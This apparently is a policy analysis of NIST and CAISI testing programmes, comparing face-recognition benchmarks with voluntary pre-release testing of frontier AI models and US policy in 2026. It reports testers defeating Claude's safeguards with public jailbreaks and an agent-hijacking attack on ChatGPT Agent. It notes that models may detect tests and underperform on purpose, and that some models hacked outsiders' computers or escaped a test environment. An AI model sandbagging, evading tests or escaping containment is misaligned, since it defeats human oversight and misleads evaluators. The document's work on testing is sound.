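Even a mediocre result can be worth announcing. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reported that an algorithm had risen from 289th to 178th place in one category.

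The scores matter to buyers too. At a congressional hearing in 2020, an official from Customs and Border Protection defended the agency's use of face recognition partly by noting that its supplier was among the best performers in NIST's demographic study, according to Identity Week's *Homeland Security hearing on DHS face recognition use transcript*. Once buyers ask for scores, developers that skip the tests risk losing sales. Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics* reported that the American developer Rank One pointed out that year that several prominent rivals had not submitted software for one-to-one testing in at least three years, and advised customers to avoid them. The advice was reasonable, though Rank One had an interest in giving it.

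### What the tests miss

The software that NIST tests may not be the software that a company sells. The agreement allows prototypes that are not on the market, so a developer could submit a version that is slower and needs more computing power than the one it sells. NIST limits this by publishing each algorithm's speed and memory use, but it doesn't check what customers receive. Rank One announced that its tested algorithm was in its current product, which suggests that buyers could not assume this.

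Conditions outside the laboratory can also be much worse. *Written Statement of K Kinsey USCCR* quotes a 2024 NIST report that found error rates "often in excess of 20%" on lower-quality images, even with the more accurate algorithms. The tests leave out systems that use three-dimensional images, including Apple's Face ID, according to Biometric Update's 2022 explainer *What is the FRVT*. When police search a database, a person usually picks from a list of candidates, and Grother and colleagues did not study how well people do this.

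NIST can close some of these gaps by testing a system where people actually use it. In 2020 it agreed to test the border agency's whole face recognition process, including an upgraded algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, as Biometric Update's *NIST rolls up its sleeves to test facial recognition* reported. Such tests require both the customer and the developer to cooperate.

Accurate public scores do not prevent careless use, either. NIST had been publishing error rates for years by 2023, but it took an agency with enforcement powers, the Federal Trade Commission, to ban the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. A system in Rite Aid's shops had produced thousands of false matches.

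### Text retrieval, cryptography and voting machines

NIST has organized other tests differently. In 1992 it started the Text Retrieval Conferences (TREC) with the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA. Researchers had been testing search methods on small collections of documents, often different ones, so their results were hard to compare. NIST gave every team the same large collection and list of topics. The teams ran their own systems and sent back ranked lists of documents. Nobody could read the whole collection for every topic, so NIST pooled the highest-ranked documents from all the teams and had assessors mark the relevant ones.

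Search systems became roughly twice as effective in TREC's first six years or so. Some of that would have happened anyway, but TREC let researchers see which ideas worked and copy them, and its collections remained useful for later research. NIST also forbade participants to use their results in advertising, the opposite of its rule for face recognition. The ban makes sense for a project meant to improve a whole field, because a team that risks bad publicity may not try anything new.

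Since 1995, NIST and its Canadian counterpart have validated cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. A vendor pays an accredited private laboratory to test its module against a federal standard, and the two governments review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. Unlike the face recognition tests, this one is pass or fail. Applying is voluntary, but federal agencies must use validated modules to encrypt sensitive unclassified information, so vendors that want their business effectively need a certificate.

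Vendors benefit from the guaranteed demand, but they have often waited more than a year for a certificate, which covers only particular versions of a module. A vendor that fixes a security flaw may need another review, so customers may have to choose between the certified version and the safer one. In Federal Register (2021), NIST invited companies to help automate the process to speed it up. Such delays would be much worse for AI models, because developers replace them every few months.

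State laws can make a voluntary federal testing program mandatory in practice, as they have for voting machines. A 2002 law created the Election Assistance Commission, which issues voluntary guidelines for voting systems with technical help from NIST. Accredited laboratories test the machines, and the commission certifies those that meet the guidelines. The federal government does not require states to use certified machines, but many states' laws require federal testing or certification. A manufacturer that wants to sell nationwide therefore has to pass the federal tests.

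This system is also slow. The commission adopted its first guidelines in 2005 and did not fully replace them until 2021, by which time it had fallen far behind the technology.

| | Who runs the product in the test | Pass mark | What the public learns | Main reason to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | NIST | None | Named scores | Publicity and sales |
| Text retrieval | The participants | None | Named scores, with no advertising | Research |
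| Cryptographic modules | Private laboratories | Yes | List of validated modules | Federal purchasing rules |
| Voting systems | Private laboratories | Yes | Certificates and test reports | State laws |
| Unreleased frontier models | CAISI, often through the developer's service | None | Usually nothing | Help with finding flaws, and good relations with the government |

### NIST's tests of generative AI

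NIST has already applied some of these designs to generative AI, outside CAISI. Its GenAI programme, launched in 2024, sets two kinds of participant against each other. In the text pilot, some teams submitted systems that wrote summaries meant to pass for human work, and others submitted systems that tried to detect the machine-written ones. Each side made the test harder for the other, so NIST did not have to design all the difficult cases itself.

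Another programme from 2024, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), tests applications with prepared questions, with people who try to make them misbehave, and with ordinary users. One of its pilot tasks was to discuss a television series without revealing the plot. This was a harmless way to test whether an AI system can be helpful on a subject while withholding certain information about it. NIST could discuss the results openly, but a model that withholds plot details might not withhold information about nerve agents as reliably.

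The testbed programme that NIST launched in July 2026 most resembles the face recognition tests, but it started with only one model, so it lacked the competition that makes companies care about their rank.

### How far the comparison with frontier AI goes

The biggest difference is what developers want from the test. A face recognition company gains from a high score, so it will submit its best software and work hard to improve it. In a test of dangerous abilities, a high score counts against the developer, so it has no reason to help testers find everything its model can do and might even prefer that they do a slightly poor job. Hacking is a partial exception, because customers who defend computer systems will pay for the same skill.

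NIST also has much less control over a frontier model than over face recognition software. Face recognition developers hand over their software, which lets NIST repeat a test if it later finds a mistake. When CAISI tests a model through a cloud service, it might not notice if the developer changed the model during the test. Getting a copy of the model would solve this problem, but NIST would then have to guard the weights.

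NIST can use the same photographs for years because developers receive only the scores. CAISI loses that protection whenever it sends its questions to a cloud service, so its test data are harder to keep secret. Even with only the scores, a developer could learn over many submissions which changes raise its score. This is presumably one reason for NIST's four-month wait between submissions.

The number of developers also matters. More than 100 developers make face recognition software, so a buyer can ignore one that refuses to be tested. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, and many customers would keep using the best one even if its developer had skipped a government test. But with so few developers, CAISI could plausibly test every leading model, and people would notice if one were missing, though only if CAISI published a list of the models it had tested.

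Face recognition tests have clear correct answers, because government records nearly always establish whether two photographs show the same person. Some of CAISI's tests are almost as clear, such as whether a program meant to break into a browser succeeds. Whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen is much harder to define, since it depends on the person's training, equipment and patience. The result also depends on the testers' prompts, tools and computing budget. Face recognition software receives photographs and returns scores, so testers can't change its results by wording a request differently.

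Harmless test results are easy to publish. Publishing a biometric system's false match rate helps buyers and gives impostors only a vague idea of which systems are weak, but publishing an AI model's good answers about nerve agents could help a murderer. CAISI can avoid part of this risk by publishing scores without the questions or answers, as it did for hacking by Chinese models, though a criminal could still use the scores to choose which model to download.

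NIST could most directly copy its face recognition tests to test defenses against agent hijacking. Developers want to do well on such a test, their customers want to know which ones do, and a simulated attack clearly succeeds or fails. NIST would have to keep writing new attacks, because developers would train their models to resist the old ones. CAISI has already published hijacking results comparing Chinese and American models, so it has much of the method, but it would need permission to publish again.

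## What voluntary testing agreements can and cannot show

NIST publishes a named score for every developer that sends it face recognition software. It discloses much less under its agreements with AI companies. It has announced which companies signed, but it has published detailed results for only two American models that it tested before release, both in late 2024.

The agreements have helped companies fix real flaws. They are much less useful as evidence that any particular model is safe, and they provide no evidence about models whose developers did not take part.

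### What the companies agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the office in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum set up access for the institute to the company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

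Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed voluntary testing agreements in May 2026. NIST said it had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The new agreements allow classified testing and are meant to adapt as AI changes.

NIST has described these agreements but does not appear to have published them. Outsiders therefore don't know how long before release a company must provide a model, who decides whether a model is "major", or what happens if a company withdraws. They also don't know the names of most of the models in CAISI's 40-odd evaluations. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency and did not include every frontier company.

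Neither announcement mentions Meta or Amazon. Either company could have an arrangement that NIST hasn't announced, but the public can't tell. Meta's absence looks worse after the summer of 2026. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose systems hacked outsiders' computers during testing.

Google, Microsoft and xAI signed voluntary testing agreements 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic did, and all three released models in between.

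### The published tests of late 2024

The US institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. They gave each company their findings before the model came out and published them about two to four weeks afterwards.

Both tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The Claude test also covered safeguards. For o1, experts from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency helped with the American hacking tests, while the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

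The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The o1 test included the upgraded Claude among its comparison models.

| Test | Claude, November report | Best comparison model | o1, December report | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
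| Apprentice-level hacking (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving AI models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of the differences between models' scores are too small to mean much. In the American hacking test, Claude solved 13 of 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. With so few challenges, the standard error on a score like Claude's is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of one challenge is almost no evidence of which model is better at hacking. NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

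Scores also changed between the two reports, although all four comparison models in December had been tested in November. In November, none of them solved more than 36 percent of the apprentice-level hacking tasks, but in December one solved 46 percent. The best general reasoning score among the four rose from 47 to 58 percent. On improving AI models, Claude scored 57 percent in November, but in December no comparison model scored above 49. Neither of NIST's summaries explains these changes. The testers may have changed the tasks or the program that ran the models. If so, a month of changes to the test could alter a model's score by 10 points without any change to the model.

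Access to tools also affected the results. On multiple-choice biology questions, Claude did significantly worse than human experts in most categories. But with software for analyzing DNA and protein sequences, it beat the experts on questions about those sequences, which a test without the tools would not have shown. The British institute did not publish its biology findings for either model.

American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, and British testers could do so routinely. NIST said this was consistent with research on other AI systems, which suggests the problem is not limited to Claude.

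US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said readers should not take the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They tested an early version for a limited time, and they expected real users to find better ways to use the model and defeat its safeguards. They also spent far less on running the models than a human would cost for the same work, so a user with more money might get better results.

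The version of o1 that the testers received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers worked around the problems, but NIST said a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests. OpenAI's safety report mentioned the government tests of "a version of the o1 model" but left out the results.

### What changed after a test

The best public example of a fix is from 2025, when CAISI built an attack on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer on a person's behalf. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with weaknesses in the AI itself, and it worked about half the time. CAISI staff used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. According to OpenAI, CAISI reported the attack immediately and the company fixed the problem within one business day.

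This is impressive and probably protected some of OpenAI's customers. But the result was easy to act on, because the flaw was specific, the repair was quick and leaving it unfixed would have hurt the company. A finding that a model is too good at biology might require months of work or a delayed release. NIST's two reports from 2024 don't identify anything that Anthropic or OpenAI changed before release, so outsiders can't tell how companies respond to findings that are harder to act on.

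The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that the British and American institutes help both companies find and fix weaknesses. That is probably true, but the companies wrote the detailed accounts, and a company is more likely to write about a flaw it fixed than one it chose not to fix.

The public record has thinned since then. CAISI doesn't seem to have published a full pre-release report on an American model after the one on o1, though its assessments of Chinese models include scores for newer OpenAI and Anthropic models for comparison. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the June ban on publishing began as a pause while the administration carried out Trump's order on testing.

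Both Republicans and Democrats objected. Budd (2026), the Republican senator behind the 2024 amendment on cooperation with China, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August, Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, asked Lutnick to explain the blocked reports and the missing documents about testing agreements.

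The newer tests under Trump's order are even harder to judge. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that an official gave no immediate details of how the government would report the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House's testing framework was still unpublished in September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government, but officials then declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

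The government has to keep its test questions secret, but it could publish which models it has tested, when, and against what general standard. Assurance means justified confidence that a system meets a stated claim, and in this case the public has neither the claim nor the evidence for it.

The director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, the Federation of American Scientists adds, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

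### How selection distorts the results

A selection effect arises when those who choose to take a test differ from those who don't. Under voluntary agreements, companies can affect the results at several points:

1. A company decides whether to sign an agreement.
2. It decides which models to offer, at least where the agreement leaves room for doubt.
3. It decides how early to provide a model and in what version.
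4. After the test, it may have a say in what the public learns, and it can advertise a good result.

Suppose companies build 100 models, 20 of which have a serious flaw. Developers usually have some idea which models are likely to do badly in testing, so they submit 60 of the 80 sound models and only 5 of the 20 flawed ones. The testers make no mistakes and find a flaw in 5 of the 65 models, or about 8 percent. Of the 35 untested models, 15 have a flaw, or about 43 percent.

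Now suppose the companies agree to publish the results for 50 of the sound models and one of the flawed ones. Every published result is correct, but the public sees one bad result in 51, or about 2 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent.

Voluntary testing may bias CAISI's results in two ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make some of the most capable models in the world, so the models CAISI tests may be better than average at hacking or biology, and the results could overstate what a typical model can do. These developers may also take more care over safeguards than companies that stay out, so the results could understate how easily a typical model can be misused. Nobody can correct for either bias without a list of which companies declined and which models they withheld.

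### Why silence does not force companies to disclose

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out a good argument, in separate 1981 papers, that voluntary disclosure ought to work anyway. For example, five companies might sell products with safety scores from 1 to 5. Each company knows its own score, and customers know only the range.

If nobody discloses, customers treat every product as average, a 3. The companies with a 5 and a 4 are better than that, so they publish their scores. Customers then infer that the silent companies average 2, so the company with a 3 publishes. The remaining two now average 1.5, so the company with a 2 publishes. Only the worst company stays silent, and customers know it has the lowest score. Economists call this unraveling, and if it happened with AI models, Congress wouldn't need to require disclosure.

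The argument works only if customers know that a silent company has a score it could reveal. CAISI doesn't publish a list of its tests, so customers can't tell whether a company with no published result failed, passed confidentially, or never took part.

Companies must also be free to disclose scores that customers can check. Much of the work on weapons is classified, and CAISI has been under orders not to publish since June 2026. A company could announce that it did well, but customers would have no way to verify the claim.

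A more basic problem is that most of the harm falls on people who don't buy the models. A bank that buys an AI model cares a lot about whether it leaks the bank's data, and much less about whether someone else could use it to grow a pathogen. Even if the bank correctly guessed that a developer was withholding a bad result on biology, it might still buy that developer's model if it was the best one for the bank's work.

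Unraveling is often incomplete even where the conditions look much better, as with products that are easier to judge than a frontier model. Alan Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressing before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Low-fat dressings already had labels, but most of the fattier ones did not. After the law took effect, the fattiest dressings lost market share. Shoppers had evidently not inferred from a missing label that a dressing was likely to be high in fat.

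### Voluntary programmes and their record

The chemical industry offers a discouraging precedent. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety practices, but the association had no real penalties for those that didn't. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies and found that the members were improving more slowly.

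This shows that the public could learn very little about how a company was behaving from its membership in the programme. It doesn't show that the programme made any company worse, since companies with bigger problems may have been keener to join. CAISI's agreements have an advantage over the early Responsible Care programme because outside experts examine the product. But the public can't see what the experts find, so a company's signature on an agreement is about as informative as membership was.

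AI companies have a mixed record of keeping their voluntary promises. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded 16 companies on the promises they made to the Biden administration. The average score was a little over half. OpenAI scored highest, and most of the companies scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft. The study relied on public evidence, so some companies may have done more than it credited, but a promise that only the company can check is of little use to outsiders.

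In autumn 2026 the Trump White House and some of the leading AI companies released a similar voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation. ABC News, apparently describing the same agreement, reported that Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and that his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

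### Limits that remain when a company cooperates

Testers usually get an early version of a model for a short time. They need part of that time to learn to run it properly, as the o1 test showed. After release, millions of people can experiment with the model for months. Some will be better than the testers at a particular trick, and a few will have bad intentions.

Limited access makes test results harder to interpret. If testers can only send questions to a model through the developer's service, they see its answers but may not see the filters, instructions and training that produced them. CAISI often gets versions with fewer safeguards, so refusals are less of a problem, but a model can still score low because testers failed to draw out its full abilities.

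Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. A model that does might behave more carefully than it would with a real user, or do worse on purpose. Testers can make tasks more realistic and compare a model's behavior across settings, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue that it is a test.

After a test, developers may update a model, give it new tools or adjust its filters, sometimes without changing its name. A test of a chatbot in March may be a poor guide to the same chatbot in June if it has since gained access to email and a web browser. The 2024 agreements rightly allow testing after release, but nothing public shows how often CAISI repeats a test.

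Outsiders can help check a model once it is widely available. The British and American governments published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and a few weeks later, in August 2026, a researcher cited by Khanna reported that it had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. Few people outside the company can check an American model before its release, so a mistake by the government's testers is likely to go unnoticed until customers have it.

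CAISI also depends on the companies' goodwill. Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in government, and it can't do its job if companies stop sending it models. It therefore has a reason to avoid offending them. There is no public evidence that CAISI has softened a finding, but it has published so few findings that such evidence would probably not exist even if it had.

The center also has reason to please the White House. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross around April 2026 to help manage the center. Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought closer ties could bring the center more prominence and money. Both could happen, but more money would not make up for altered findings.

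### How much a clean test proves

Suppose testers try to make a model do something dangerous n times, and it never does. It is tempting to conclude that the risk is close to zero. If each trial is independent and has the same chance of failure p, the chance of seeing no failures is:

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, statisticians set this equal to 5 percent and solve for p. The answer is the upper 95 percent confidence bound:

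p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Three hundred trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 percent.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
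| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A 1 percent failure rate might be fine for a tool that suggests recipes, but it gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Running enough trials to rule out rare failures would be expensive for long tasks. If each attempt at a hacking task cost $25 in computing, three million attempts would cost $75 million, more than seven times CAISI's yearly budget. Short questions are much cheaper to run, but someone still has to write enough different ones.

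The formula also understates the upper bound, because real trials are rarely independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 prompts, each repeated ten times. If the model responds to a given prompt in much the same way every time, the 300 trials are about as informative as 30, and the upper bound is close to 10 percent. The formula also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones the model will receive later. Attackers look for prompts that nobody thought to test, and repeating the existing tests does not show how the model would respond to those.

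A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. When Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, the testers knew it could do so under those conditions. If it had failed all ten, a success rate of up to 26 percent would still have been plausible. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time. CAISI's tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can only provide evidence that it lacks that ability. A company that says its model "passed" government testing is claiming more than such tests can establish.

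### The case for voluntary access

Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that a law might produce worse tests. A company required to hand over a model will probably ask its lawyers what the minimum is, while one that wants help will share things a statute might not list. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic gave government researchers access to their models, their classifiers and even training data. Access to the classifiers lets testers find out why an attack got through as well as whether it did.

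Voluntary cooperation can also be faster. OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, while a formal order might have led to a dispute over whether the flaw was serious enough to require a fix. Agreements are easier to revise than statutes, which matters because the AI systems they cover change every few months.

This is a strong argument for keeping a cooperative programme, but a weaker one against legal requirements. Banks often share information informally with their supervisors, even though the supervisors can also demand it. A law could set a minimum, such as telling the government about a new frontier model and providing it for a fixed period, and leave companies free to offer more. Some companies might become less open if they thought volunteered evidence would lead to penalties. The House bills limit how regulators may use such evidence because of this worry.

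The companies also had a reason beyond goodwill to cooperate in 2026, because the administration's export controls on Anthropic had shown that it could restrict their models.

The quality of access also varies widely between companies. The deep access that defenders describe comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have worked with the government since 2024 and have publicly said they want to. Their cooperation is weak evidence of what a more reluctant developer would provide, and testers can learn nothing about a model before release if its developer refuses access.

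## Whether voluntary testing leads to compulsory testing

In February 2026, Maria Cantwell reintroduced a bill that would write CAISI into law without giving it any power over companies. By early December, members of Congress had drafted three bills that would let the government block the release of a dangerous model. A run of alarming incidents seems to have done much more to bring about these three bills than voluntary testing, which probably helped a little.

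### Two theories of what voluntary testing does

The hopeful theory goes roughly as follows:

1. A law that sets a safety standard for AI models is useless unless someone can measure whether a model meets it.
2. Government testers learn to measure models by practicing on real ones, and companies will lend them models on voluntary terms.
3. Years of competent, discreet testing give companies less reason to fear a legal requirement and lawmakers more reason to think it would work.
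4. So voluntary testing makes compulsory testing more likely.

The first premise is hard to dispute. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, warns that the government could fall too far behind companies to do its job, and complains that CAISI has no statute or proper funding. But the think tank wants a capable government so that the United States can win the AI race, not so that it can regulate AI companies. Many of CAISI's supporters agree, which weakens the conclusion that voluntary testing will lead to compulsory testing, because a legal requirement needs political support as well as good measurement.

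The pessimistic theory has quite different premises:

1. Congress seldom regulates an industry until enough people are worried about it.
2. A voluntary scheme makes people less worried, because the government appears to be dealing with the problem.
3. Testers who need the companies' goodwill avoid conflict with them, so they rarely ask for stronger powers.
4. So voluntary testing delays compulsory testing.

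The second premise is the doubtful one. Voluntary testing could make the public more worried if testers found something frightening, or if a well-known company refused to take part. But people would have to hear about it first, and CAISI has published very little about American models.

### What happened to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework

People who hope voluntary testing will lead to compulsory testing favor NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as a precedent. The framework is a set of guidelines for preventing, detecting and recovering from cyberattacks. In 2012 the Senate considered a bill with mandatory security standards for critical infrastructure such as power plants. The sponsors made the standards voluntary to win votes, but the bill still failed. President Obama then ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework instead, which it published in February 2014 after a series of public workshops.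 Later that year, Congress wrote NIST's role in developing such voluntary standards into law. In May 2017 President Trump ordered the head of every federal agency to use the framework.

The framework therefore became compulsory after a little over three years, but only for federal agencies. A president can give agencies orders without asking Congress, and agencies already had a legal duty to secure their computers. NIST had written the framework mainly for private companies, but they never came under a general duty to use it. The closest equivalent for AI would be an order that agencies buy only models CAISI has tested, much like the rule on cryptographic modules. Such an order wouldn't affect developers willing to give up sales to federal agencies.

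Pipelines are a better example of voluntary guidelines turning into requirements for private companies. The Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security as well as airport security, had published voluntary guidelines for pipelines for about a decade. In May 2021 a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline interrupted fuel supplies to much of the East Coast. Within three weeks the agency ordered pipeline operators to report attacks and check their defenses against its guidelines. Having guidelines already in place let the agency move quickly, but it had also had the legal power to issue such orders for years and did not use it on pipelines until the attack prompted it to.

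Other voluntary schemes have stayed voluntary. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other, but doesn't require them to share anything. More than a decade later, Congress hasn't made this sharing compulsory, although it passed a separate law in 2022 on reporting serious attacks.

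The scheme's supporters seem happy with it. Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) credits the 2015 law with a decade of success and uses it as the model for a bipartisan bill that Schiff introduced in July. The bill would let AI companies coordinate on delaying or limiting the release of high-risk models if they first gave written notice. A voluntary scheme that works reasonably well may leave little reason to replace it, which is a milder version of what the pessimists fear.

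### What the June 2026 order says

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had worried officials since its launch in April, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, joined meetings with Anthropic about Mythos and reportedly pushed for a voluntary approach, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the final order cut the review period from 90 days in an earlier version to 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry.

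The section on frontier models in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, has three parts.

Agencies first had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Because the threshold depends only on hacking, a model that could help someone design a pathogen would not qualify if it were mediocre at hacking.

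The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for early access. Developers could ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it and help choose the "trusted partners" that would receive it before other customers. The government could have the model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners did, though a developer could offer much less and stay within the order's wording. The order has no procedure for a developer that never asks whether its model qualifies. The Congressional Research Service listed refusals as one possible gap in coverage, along with narrow criteria and reviews too short to find the risks.

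The last part rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models, but it only limits what agencies may do under that section of the order. A later section preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and the Commerce Department already had authority over exports.

PPC Land compares the framework to a mandatory requirement in Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked. The comparison is loose, since Biden's order required developers of very large models to report their safety tests, not to hand over the models. But the earlier requirement fits poorly with the hopeful theory that voluntary testing leads to compulsory testing, because Biden ordered compulsory reporting ten months before OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first voluntary testing agreements, and the voluntary testing continued after the compulsory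 reporting ended.

### From the export order to the Super Intelligence Force

Within about two weeks of Trump's order, the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government required the company to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

CAISI doesn't appear to have initiated the controls. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Amazon told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, that it had concerns about safety at Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells its models. Lutnick's department then sent the letter imposing the controls, and a senior official praised him for "fixing a problem".

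OpenAI also restricted the release of its GPT-5.6 model that summer. This could mean that companies had become afraid of the government, but a company might have its own reasons to restrict a model that is good at hacking.

The administration had finalized the voluntary framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It met OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only selected companies would know the details. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. This was a reasonable request, because outsiders can't tell how voluntary the framework is without knowing what happens to a company that declines to use it.

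On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways;
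- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees all of this and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

None of the four involves a test by the government. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among the six companies.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves. At the same event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. But the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

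Google, Meta and OpenAI had already signed the Biden White House's voluntary commitments in 2023, and Nvidia joined in a second round, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Congress never made those commitments binding, so they are at least one good example for people who doubt that voluntary testing leads to compulsory testing.

The 2026 accord soon became a little firmer. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. By early December, the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write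 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The government's response to any company that misses the deadline should show how voluntary the accord is.

### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thinks the administration has in practice created a compulsory system. It argues that a programme is not really voluntary if the government punishes companies that refuse its requests, and that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. Hashim and colleagues similarly say that a new bill to license AI models would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

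The administration presents itself as an opponent of such control. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, praises Trump for eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". The order itself explicitly rejects licensing.

Both sides are partly right. The order doesn't require developers to ask permission to release a model. But after June, any developer with a model that was very good at hacking knew the government could take it off the market, and would have been foolish to ignore a request for early access.

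Still, "licensing" is an exaggeration, because one suspension does not show that every frontier model needed the government's approval. It also isn't clear that the government was punishing Anthropic. Officials may have had a real security concern about the model, which worried people well outside the administration too. Anthropic had been in a contract dispute with the Defense Department, which gives some reason to suspect revenge, but that suspicion is not evidence of a licensing system.

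A formal licensing law would in some ways be easier on companies, because it would normally include published criteria, a deadline for the government's decision and a right of appeal. In the summer of 2026, developers had to guess what officials wanted under an unpublished framework.

The episode is weak evidence for or against the hopeful theory that voluntary testing leads to compulsory testing. The government did compel a company to withdraw a model, but it used export powers much older than CAISI, so those powers didn't come from voluntary testing. CAISI's tests may have helped officials decide how to use them.

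### What CAISI kept

The June order does not mention CAISI. It requires the lead agencies to consult NIST's director, among other officials, on the benchmark and the framework. But it does not list NIST or the Commerce Department among those the National Security Agency's director consults when deciding whether a particular model qualifies.

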